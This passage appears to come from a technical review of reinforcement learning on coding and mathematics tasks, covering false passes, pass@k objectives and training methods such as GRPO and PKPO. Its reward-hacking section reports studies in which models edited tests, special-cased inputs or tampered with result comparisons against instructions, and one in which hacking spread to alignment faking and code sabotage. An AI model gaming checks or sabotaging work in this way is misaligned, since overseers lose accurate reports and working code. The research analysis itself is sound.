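The table shows the percentage of correct choices by the best version at each size. Guessing would be right about 32 percent of the time, so the small verifier learned only a little. The large one held up well against stronger programmers and misleading changes, but chose wrongly in a third of the cases where a wrong program was nearly right. Those cases most resemble false passes, where a verifier would be most useful as a supplement to tests.

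Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not use the verifiers as rewards for training a code-writing model, because that would have cost too much. Accuracy on a fixed set of programs is weak evidence of how well a verifier would work as a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe several learned judges that did well in such evaluations but failed when a model trained against them long enough to find outputs they wrongly accepted.

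### Reward hacking in coding tasks

The false passes in Zhang's experiment came from failed attempts to solve the problem. Reward hacking includes passing the tests without attempting a solution. A coding agent can often read the tests and edit files in the same project, so it can pass in ways unrelated to the task. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated search that, for 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. The search doesn't show how often models exploit such gaps in the tests.

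In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this behavior directly by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, a function must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range from 10 to 20 and k = 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers instructed the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore violated the instructions, so the ideal score was zero.

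GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had changed, and 54 percent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. To pass, models edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs or interfered with how the tests compared results. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

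These rates are for models from 2025 in a situation designed to elicit this behavior, and the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning caused it. For more recent systems, Gupta and Joshi cite a study of automatic graders for tool-using agents, in which 13 leading models exploited the graders in 0 to 22.3 percent of cases.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack the rewards. It also began to pretend that it shared its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage code, including the code for the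 study, although the training had not rewarded any of these behaviors. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behavior in chat-like tests, but the problems persisted when the model worked as an agent.

This result may not apply to every false pass. Zhang points out that honest mistakes lack the element of cheating that seems to drive the wider effect, though neither study tested whether rewarding such mistakes also causes that effect. The Anthropic experiment also supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so it shows what reward hacking can lead to but not how often ordinary training leads to reward hacking.

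### Instructions and access to the tests

The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a trained model cheats. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt told them only to implement the description and not to modify the tests. When the prompt also told them to stop and explain any faulty test, the rates fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. Stricter wording had much less effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

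Zhong and colleagues also let the models end a task by asking for human help. This reduced cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but the models could still write special cases for them. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised cheating from 33 to 38 percent and honest success from 80 to 83 percent, averaged over the models.

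One remedy in the Anthropic study, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, so its programs are as wrong as before. But the hacking mostly doesn't lead to sabotage or other bad behavior in other situations, presumably because the model no longer associates hacking with breaking rules. Preventing the hacking also worked, as did more varied safety training.

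### Penalties and repairs during training

Penalties have helped in at least one case where a model could overwrite the program that scored it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems. The researchers then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the cheating, and lowered the advantage of samples that showed it strongly. The cheating rate fell to 24.9 percent, and the share of problems the model solved honestly rose to 12.0 percent. Suppressing the pattern only when the model wrote its answers was less effective, leaving the cheating rate at 72.3 percent. The penalty method requires a known example of the cheating.

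A more direct approach is to close the loopholes. One project cut successful exploits of agent graders from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing legitimate success. Automatic repairs still have to be checked, because in another project 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to fix weak suites were defective and rejected the developers' own correct patch. Filtering the data used for imitation can also prevent hacking. After six models were trained to imitate solutions, only 1.2 percent of which contained hacking, two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Selecting those solutions by true correctness instead of by reward removed this effect.

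Correcting the reward with a formula works only if the checker's errors occur at a fixed rate. If the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b are known, replacing the measured reward r with (r − a) / (1 − a − b) makes it right on average. But when a model learns to produce false passes, a rises and the correction soon becomes inaccurate. Occasionally using a fully reliable checker has the same limitation. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, where learning would otherwise have stalled at a lasting plateau, using one at every tenth step was enough to reduce the stall to a delay. Preventing a collapse took a reliable check at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the response that the faulty checker rewarded.

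## 2024 to 2026: Does training on passes reduce what many attempts can find?

In 2024, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They sampled many answers per question from the model before and after reinforcement learning, and scored them by pass@k and by majority voting, which counts a question as solved if the most common answer is right. On both GSM8K and MATH, training raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k.

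Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30 percent of its samples and the same wrong answer in 40 percent. A vote over many samples picks the wrong answer, although pass@64 is practically 1. If training changes the shares to 50 and 20 percent, the vote picks the right answer, but pass@64 barely changes.

Shao and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its fundamental abilities. They suspected that their setup was partly responsible, because all the questions came from the earlier imitation stage and the model explored only by ordinary random sampling.

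### Trained and untrained models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this much more widely. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and questions about images. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model, using the same prompts and temperature, and treated pass@k at large k as a measure of which problems a model can solve at all.

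On every benchmark, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about nine points at k = 128. DAPO's model had a large lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 at small k, but it also fell behind eventually.

The main comparison for code used CodeR1-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. An earlier version of the paper gives results for 880 LiveCodeBench problems. Training raised pass@1 from 23.8 to 28.1 percent. With 128 samples, however, the starting model solved about 50 percent and the trained model 42.8 percent, and the starting model's solve rate was still rising steeply as samples were added. The current version uses 279 newer problems, adds DeepCoder-14B and reaches the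 same conclusion.

Yue and colleagues also list which of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems each model solved. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common. The trained model therefore solved one problem that the starting model had not, but missed four that it had.

To see how the effect develops, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

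| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4. The early loss was small and depended on the algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, PPO and two others finished with a pass@256 of 69.2 to 69.7 percent on the test problems, no worse than the starting model. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also gave a higher pass@128, but it used more computation per step, and pass@1 was still lower.

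Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that a trained model's reasoning stays within the bounds of its starting model. They show that the starting model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. The crossing curves show a net loss of solved problems, but a trained model can still solve a few that its starting model did not, as happened on LiveCodeBench. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well above its own starting model along the whole curve.

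### How rewarding passes can narrow a model

In the toy model of false passes, whichever kind of passing program was more common at the start grew faster. The same happens when both kinds are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected policy-gradient step changes the number that sets each program's log-probability (before normalization) in proportion to

π(y) × (R(y) − p)

where p is the pass rate. Suppose the model writes correct program A with probability 0.3, a different correct program B with probability 0.1, and a wrong program otherwise, so p is 0.4. The number for A rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the number for B by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, while the number for the wrong program falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After one step of this size, A has a probability of 0.38 and B of 0.11.

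Both programs have the same advantage, but the model samples A three times as often, so training reinforces A more. If training continues in small steps until 99 percent of samples pass, A's probability rises to 0.95 and B's falls to 0.04, lower than at the start, even though B was correct every time.

For independent samples, pass@k on a problem depends only on the pass rate, not on how many different programs pass. The pass rate on this problem rose from 0.40 to 0.99, so pass@k rose for every k. Less variety lowers pass@k only if the pass rate falls on some problem.

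Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.2. Its average pass@1 is 0.20, and its average pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. After training, it solves the first problem with probability 0.8 and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 doubles to 0.40, but its average pass@10 drops to 0.50. Because the trained model never solves the second problem, its average pass@k cannot exceed 0.50, and the original model overtakes it at k = 4.

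Training can lower a model's pass rate on one problem because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. If training reinforces a habit that works on most problems, such as trying a greedy algorithm first, the model may also apply it to a problem where the habit fails. The reward does little to prevent this. When a model solves a problem only 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of its groups of eight attempts contain no correct program, and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. For problems outside the training set, the reward does nothing to prevent it. This explanation fits the crossing curves, but Yue and colleagues did not trace individual losses to such habits.

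### Prolonged training

The 2025 paper ProRL, which introduced a recipe for long runs of reinforcement learning, challenged this pessimistic view. It argued that the narrowing appears mainly in fields where the starting model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand what a model can solve elsewhere. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The recipe combined GRPO, DAPO's asymmetric clipping and dynamic sampling, and a KL penalty, and periodically replaced the reference model to keep a long run from stalling.

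Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested ProRL's models with far more samples, up to 16,384 per question on some puzzles, and compared which questions each model had solved at least once. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL.

Results on the puzzles were mixed. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL answered 96 percent of the questions correctly with one attempt and the starting model answered 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tried. On leg-counting puzzles, ProRL scored 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model scored 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

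Prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model did not solve in thousands of attempts, but the ProRL models lost more problems than they gained. Across all the mathematics and other benchmarks in the main comparison, the first model gained 36 problems and lost 163, and a second version gained 48 and lost 175.

The results for code were closer. The table shows how many of 323 LiveCodeBench problems each trained model and its starting model solved within 2,048 attempts.

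| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 129 | 10 | 21 | 163 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 197 | 5 | 6 | 115 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 196 | 5 | 7 | 115 |

For the two larger models, the net loss is one or two problems, too few to matter. Chance also produces gains and losses. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 in 2,048 has a 63 percent chance of being solved in any one test of 2,048 attempts, so one of two equally good models would often solve it when the other didn't. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ProRL's 21 to 10 would occur about 7 percent of the time. On this evidence, the loss on code at very large k is small and may be close to zero for some models.

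### Attempts that include tests and repairs

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to test and revise its own programs. It started from DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and trained it further on 11,151 contest problems. The model writes a program, then tests for it. A Python interpreter runs them, and the model uses the results to revise the program. Training allowed up to three turns.

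In ReVeal, the reward for the final program is five times the share of the dataset's tests it passes, plus or minus 1 for the format. The reward for each revision also includes the change in that share from the previous program, and the reward for each set of tests is the share that a reference solution passes. ReVeal credits the reward for good tests only to the turn in which the model wrote them. Otherwise the model could collect that reward by writing a trivial program that is easy to test.

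On LiveCodeBench, ordinary reinforcement learning on single programs improved on the starting model's pass@k only for k below 32, while ReVeal beat both at every k from 1 to 128. The comparison favors ReVeal, however, because each of its attempts could include up to ten turns. At k = 128, it could write up to 1,280 programs, with test results along the way, while the other models wrote 128 without feedback. With only one turn each, ReVeal's pass@1 was 34.8 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for ordinary training, so ReVeal had also improved the first program. That result doesn't show whether ReVeal would still lead at large k without the extra turns.

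### Runs that raised pass@k throughout

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with three algorithms. All three raised pass@k at every k measured. The table shows the percentage of 1,506 problems solved, with one training run per algorithm.

| k | Before training | GRPO | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
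| 1 | 19.24 | 42.55 | 45.06 | 46.60 |
| 4 | 38.57 | 56.10 | 57.41 | 60.91 |
| 8 | 47.43 | 61.38 | 61.96 | 66.22 |
| 16 | 55.43 | 65.74 | 65.85 | 70.46 |
| 32 | 62.68 | 69.39 | 69.19 | 73.90 |

GGPO, the method the paper introduces, partly counteracts the tendency to favor common answers. It gives each answer y in a group a weight proportional to

exp(R(y)/β) × π_ref(y) / π(y)

where π_ref is a reference copy of the model, which GGPO updates every 160 steps. An answer whose share of the total weight is above average becomes more likely. With β = 0.01, correct answers normally take almost all the weight. Among them, those whose probability has grown least since the last update of the reference get the most. If correct answer A has become three times as likely and correct answer B one and a half times as likely, B gets twice the weight of A. AGRO, an earlier method, uses the same reward and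 reference but a different loss.

The weighting may explain why GGPO's lead over GRPO was larger at k = 32 than at k = 1, but it can't explain why training raised pass@32, since plain GRPO also raised it.

Two other 2026 papers report gains that are harder to attribute to reinforcement learning alone or to compare with pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. It finds problems near the limit of what the model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, then applies reinforcement learning. Because the teacher supplies solutions the model might never have found, the gains resemble those from imitating a stronger model. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), a code model had to write a solver for an optimization task. The best of 64 programs from the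 untrained model left a gap of 28.7 percent to the reference result, and reinforcement learning did better with the same prompt. This is direct evidence of a gain on code, though 64 samples is a modest number.

### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of k. In Zhang and Zhang's results, GRPO's lead over the untrained model shrank from 14.0 points at k = 8 to 10.3 at k = 16 and 6.7 at k = 32. If the lead kept shrinking by about 3.6 points with each doubling of k, the curves would cross a little above k = 100, within the range where Yue and colleagues saw crossings. GGPO's curve would cross near k = 250. These are rough extrapolations, but they show that a gain at every k up to 32 is compatible with a loss at 256. The trained model would usually be better for someone who can test ten programs, but it might be worse for someone who draws hundreds.

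Very large k can also hide damage. If the second problem's pass rate in the two-problem example falls to 0.01 instead of zero, pass@10 is 0.55, but pass@1000 is almost 1. The model can still solve the problem, but it needs on average twenty times as many samples as before.

The length of training also matters, but its effect varies. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO on mathematics. On one benchmark of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent. The model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On AIME 2025, it made a small net gain partway through and then lost it. ProRL trained for much longer with measures to preserve exploration and kept some gains. This suggests that the training method and the range of training problems matter more than the number of steps.

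Keeping a model's token choices random is not enough to keep its answers varied. During ProRL's training, the model's wording became more varied (average next-token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52), but its attempts reached the same final answer more often (answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66).

The starting model's ability also limits what an experiment can find. If the model already solves every problem within the allowed number of samples, as DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model did on one mathematics test, training can only maintain or reduce the number solved. A weaker starting model leaves more room for gains, but some of those gains may come from format alone. The model that ProRL started from often wrote puzzle answers in a form that the checker rejected, so Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more forms. Without such changes, a model that learned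 only the expected format would appear to have learned to solve new problems.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5 percent of the time. The starting model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. After they removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not seem to explain the crossing on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

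Yue and colleagues considered pass@k reliable for code because a program can hardly pass a good set of tests by guesswork. But as a model writes more programs for a problem, it becomes more likely that a wrong one will pass and the problem will count as solved. If the model wrote a wider variety of wrong programs before training, it had more chances to produce one that passes, so weak tests could exaggerate how much ability the model lost in training. They could also hide a loss if the trained model often writes a wrong program that passes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false passes can affect their counts. Checking the programs that passed on the problems a model gained or lost would show how much of the difference is real.

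None of these explanations helps with problems whose pass rate is practically zero. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) note that neither sampling nor ordinary reinforcement learning can solve such problems, because the model never produces a correct program to select or reward. They train a model to divide a problem into smaller functions, write several versions of each, and recombine them. If a solution needs three functions and the model gets each right one time in ten, ten complete programs would include a correct one only 1 percent of the time. Ten versions of each function would contain a correct combination 28 percent of the time, although finding it could mean testing a thousand programs. On LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, DecompRL overtook both standard reinforcement learning and versions meant to preserve variety once the budget exceeded 100,000 tokens per problem.

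## 2025: Objectives that reward a set of attempts

Training on single attempts can lower a model's pass rate on some problems until even a large set of samples contains no correct program. If someone will test several programs anyway, training can instead maximize the chance that at least one of them works. Bunel and colleagues tried something similar in 2018 by rewarding the best program in a set of Karel programs. Between December 2024 and October 2025, five groups developed ways to train language models for this goal.

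### The gradient of pass@k

With rewards of 0 and 1, pass@k on a problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the pass rate of a single sample. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters gives

∇pass@k = k (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

Ordinary training follows ∇p, the gradient of pass@1. The gradient of pass@k is ∇p multiplied by a positive factor, so on any one problem both objectives push the model in the same direction. They differ only in how much weight they give each problem. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time, 1 for one it solves about 26 percent of the time, and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also adds weight to hard problems, but it adds just as much to very easy ones.

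Since pass@k on a single problem depends only on the pass rate, it contains no reward for variety as such. Variety becomes useful when the model cannot tell which approach a problem needs. Suppose that 60 percent of the problems of some kind need a greedy algorithm and the other 40 percent need dynamic programming, that the model cannot tell them apart, and that it always carries out the chosen method correctly. If it chooses the greedy algorithm with probability a, its average success rates are

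pass@1 = 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a)

pass@8 = 0.6(1 − (1 − a)⁸) + 0.4(1 − a⁸)

Pass@1 is highest at a = 1, where the model always tries the greedy algorithm and solves 60 percent of the problems, however many attempts it gets. Pass@8 is highest at a = 0.51, where it reaches 99.6 percent but pass@1 falls to 50 percent.

The small weights on easier problems also limit gains in pass@1. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 40 points to its pass@1 but only 0.4 points to its pass@8, so training for pass@8 barely rewards the improvement.

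As p approaches zero, the weight approaches k for every problem, so for a model that fails nearly everywhere, training for pass@k is much like ordinary training with larger steps. Training for pass@k also gives false passes more influence. If a model cannot solve a problem but 2 percent of its programs falsely pass the tests, that problem gets 111 times the weight of one the model solves half the time.

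For rewards between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests passed, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected best reward among k samples. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, trace its policy gradient to earlier work by Koyamada and colleagues:

∇max@k = E[ max(R₁, …, R_k) × (∇log π(y₁) + … + ∇log π(y_k)) ]

The simplest way to estimate the gradient of such an objective is to draw k samples and give each the best reward in the group. A program that doesn't compile then earns full credit if another program in its group passes. These errors cancel on average, but the estimates are very noisy, and the noise grows with k because the formula sums the samples' gradients instead of averaging them. The methods of 2025 differ mainly in how they divide the group's reward among its members.

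### Training for best-of-N selection

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a verifier picks one. At Google, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained models for this procedure in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. If the verifier is always right, the procedure succeeds whenever at least one of the N answers is correct, so its success rate is pass@N.

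Their method for this case starts from the distribution of the answers that the verifier picks. Write f for the chance that a single answer is wrong. The verifier picks a given correct answer y with probability

π(y) × (1 − f^N) / (1 − f)

One version of the method learns only from correct answers picked in this way. It multiplies the gradient of each one's log-probability by

N f^(N−1) (1 − f) / (1 − f^N)

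The two fractions cancel, leaving N f^(N−1), the weight in the pass@k gradient. With N = 16, the multiplier is 0.93 for a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time, 0.40 at 10 percent and 0.0002 at 50 percent. Training therefore teaches the model to imitate its rare successes and gives almost no weight to routine ones.

For code, Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Their method raised pass@16 from 61.6 to 67.1 percent, a gain of nine problems out of 164, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 percent, a loss of three. On the MATH benchmark, another version of the method raised pass@32 from 60.0 to 67.0 percent.

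Real verifiers for mathematics make mistakes. Within 32 samples, the untrained model wrote a correct answer to 60 percent of the MATH problems, but a learned verifier picked a correct one for only 26.8 percent. Training the model on answers chosen by that verifier raised the 26.8 percent to 30.8 percent but did not improve pass@N much. Training on the true rewards improved pass@N a lot, but improved the accuracy of the verifier's choices much less. Verifier mistakes matter less for programs, because tests can be used to choose among the samples.

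### Crediting a sample with what the group would lose

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, gave each sample credit for its contribution to the group. With k samples per problem, the credit of sample i is the group's best reward minus the best reward without that sample:

Aᵢ = max(R₁, …, R_k) − max of the other k − 1 rewards

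Suppose the model writes four programs, each with a reward of 0 or 1. If only one passes, removing it would lower the group's best reward from 1 to 0, so its credit is 1. Removing a failing program changes nothing, so the other three get 0. If two programs pass, removing either one still leaves a pass, so all four credits are 0.

This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the best reward among the other samples doesn't depend on sample i and is therefore a valid baseline. Under pass@k, a passing program gets credit only if the other k − 1 fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Any of the k samples could be that program, so the pass@k gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p.

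The drawback is that most groups provide no training signal, because exactly one program in the group must pass. With groups of eight, this happens most often when the pass rate is 1/8, and even then only 39 percent of the time. At a pass rate of one half, it happens 3 percent of the time, whereas 99 percent of groups contain both passes and failures and would provide a signal for GRPO.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average credit from each sample's credit. In the example with one pass in four, the pass gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so training now discourages the failures too. This baseline biases the gradient because the average includes sample i's own credit. Tang and colleagues proved that the centered version maximizes the average, over the k samples, of the best reward that remains when one sample is left out. Since any k − 1 of k independent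 samples are also independent, that average is max@(k − 1). With eight samples, the centered version is therefore an exact method for pass@7 rather than pass@8, a small change in objective in return for lower variance.

### Gains at 100 samples, losses at one

The main experiment on code used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 12,275 CodeContests problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and each scored +1 if it passed all the tests and −1 otherwise. With these rewards, a lone pass gets a credit of 2 instead of 1. Tang and colleagues used both the plain policy gradient and PPO, and with each they trained the model in three ways: for single attempts, for pass@8, and with the centered variant. They tested the trained models on CodeContests and on TACO, whose problems they had removed from the training set.

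| Algorithm and objective | CodeContests test, pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | TACO hard, pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, single attempts | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Policy gradient, centered | 19.3 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 7.0 | 21.9 |
| PPO, single attempts | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 | 7.6 | 18.7 |
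| PPO, centered | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 | 7.7 | 21.3 |

With the plain policy gradient, training for pass@8 instead of single attempts lowered pass@1 by 5.6 points but raised pass@10 by 6.6 points and pass@100 by 12.0 points, the last equal to about 20 of the 165 test problems. Going from one sample to 100 added 31.2 points for the model trained for pass@8 and 13.6 points for the model trained on single attempts.

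How much pass@1 drops under pass@8 training depends on the problems, and the drop is sometimes very small. On the easier TACO problems, the plain pass@8 method scored 29.6 percent at pass@1, compared with 29.9 for ordinary training, and 48.9 percent at pass@100, compared with 38.2. The centered variant had the highest pass@100 when combined with PPO, but without PPO it was about level with the uncentered method on CodeContests. These results come from single training runs, and false passes may inflate the pass@100 of models that write more varied programs.

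Slower training could explain part of the difference. Because so many groups provide no signal, a model trained for pass@8 moves away from its starting point more slowly, so it may keep more of its original variety. But Tang and colleagues found that pass@8 rose from the beginning under the new objective and fell under the ordinary one as training went on. Slower training would not produce that rise, though it might prevent the fall.

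The objectives' results differed less for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Tang and colleagues suggested that this was because it solved so few of the problems, which fits the formula because the weights are nearly equal at low pass rates. On MATH, by contrast, the 70-billion-parameter model's pass@4 on the training problems was already about 90 percent, so few groups contained exactly one success, and the new objective had no clear advantage. On HARP, a harder set of mathematics problems, the new objective again raised pass@4 during training. The choice of objective thus matters in a middle range of difficulty, which shifts as the model improves.

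### Averaging over every subset

Tang's method ties k to the number of samples, so a team that draws 16 programs per problem has to train for pass@16. Walder and Karkhanis removed this restriction in May 2025 with Pass-at-k Policy Optimization (PKPO). They draw n samples, where n is at least k, and average the gradient estimates from every subset of size k. The unbiased estimator of pass@k averages over the same subsets.

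Without a baseline, a passing program gets a reward of k/n, and a failing one gets k/n times the share of its subsets in which some other program passes. With eight samples, two passes and k = 4, a pass gets 0.50 and a failure 0.36. That is close to giving everyone in the group the same reward, and just as noisy. Walder and Karkhanis therefore applied Tang's rule inside each subset. The credit of sample i is

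sᵢ = (1 / C(n, k)) × Σ (best reward in the subset − best reward in it without i)

where the sum runs over the subsets that contain i. For rewards of 0 and 1, a passing program gains from a subset only if the other k − 1 programs in it all fail. If c of the n samples pass, its credit is

C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

and a failing program's credit is 0.

With n = 8 and k = 4, there are 70 subsets of four programs. If only one program passes, it belongs to 35 of them and is the only pass in each, so its credit is 35/70 = 0.5. If two pass, each is the only pass in 20 subsets, so its credit is 20/70 = 0.29. If six pass, only two fail, so every subset contains at least two passes and every credit is 0.

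The alternative is to split the eight samples into two groups of four and apply Tang's rule to each. Two passing programs then earn a credit of 1 each if they are in different groups and nothing if they are in the same one. Averaged over the two groups and all possible splits, this also comes to 0.29, so PKPO gives the same result on average without depending on how the samples are split.

For rewards between 0 and 1, PKPO first sorts the samples by reward. The i-th lowest is the best member of exactly C(i − 1, k − 1) subsets, which gives an unbiased estimate of max@k:

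max@k ≈ (1 / C(n, k)) × Σ C(i − 1, k − 1) Rᵢ

For example, if four programs pass 20, 50, 60 and 100 percent of the tests and k = 2, there are six pairs. The second program is the best in one pair, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate is (0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.0) / 6 = 0.78, compared with an average reward of 0.575. A program's credit is the sum of its leads over the programs it beats, divided by six. From lowest to highest, the credits are 0, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.28. Tang's rule applied to all four would give the best program 0.4 and the others nothing. PKPO also reinforces the second-best and third-best programs, which may contain useful ideas. After sorting, the credits take very little time to compute, even when there are a huge number of subsets.

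PKPO's credits are never negative, so training never directly discourages a failed program. Takashiro and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the credits therefore do not average to zero, which leaves avoidable variance. Their correction subtracts a further baseline from each sample's credit, computed without that sample, so that the credits in each group add up to zero and the gradient stays unbiased.

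### PKPO's results on code

Walder and Karkhanis trained three open models on MBPP and tested them on HumanEval. In training, they drew 16 samples per problem and used the share of tests passed as the reward. The table gives the averages of three training runs for two of the models. In the row for k = 16, the only possible subset contains all 16 samples, so the method is the same as Tang's. Entropy regularization adds a bonus for keeping the model's token choices random.

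| Training objective | Gemma 2 9B, pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 | Llama 3.1 8B, pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 37.7 | 55.1 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| k = 4 | 36.5 | 63.6 | 69.5 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| k = 8 | 35.8 | 65.6 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| k = 16 (Tang's method) | 34.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Entropy regularization | 35.9 | 60.1 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 73.0 | 74.3 |

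Training with k = 8 lowered Gemma 2 2B's pass@1 from 19.8 to 17.9 percent and raised its pass@16 from 42.0 to 52.8 percent. Llama's pass@1 fell by almost four points, and its pass@16 rose by six and a half.

Training for pass@16 gave a lower pass@16 than training for pass@8. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noise, since training for pass@8 averages over the 12,870 ways to choose eight samples out of 16, but there is only one way to choose all 16. In practice, it seems better to train for a smaller k than to give up this averaging. Entropy regularization did little better than Tang's method at any k, although Walder and Karkhanis tried several strengths of the entropy bonus and reported the best.

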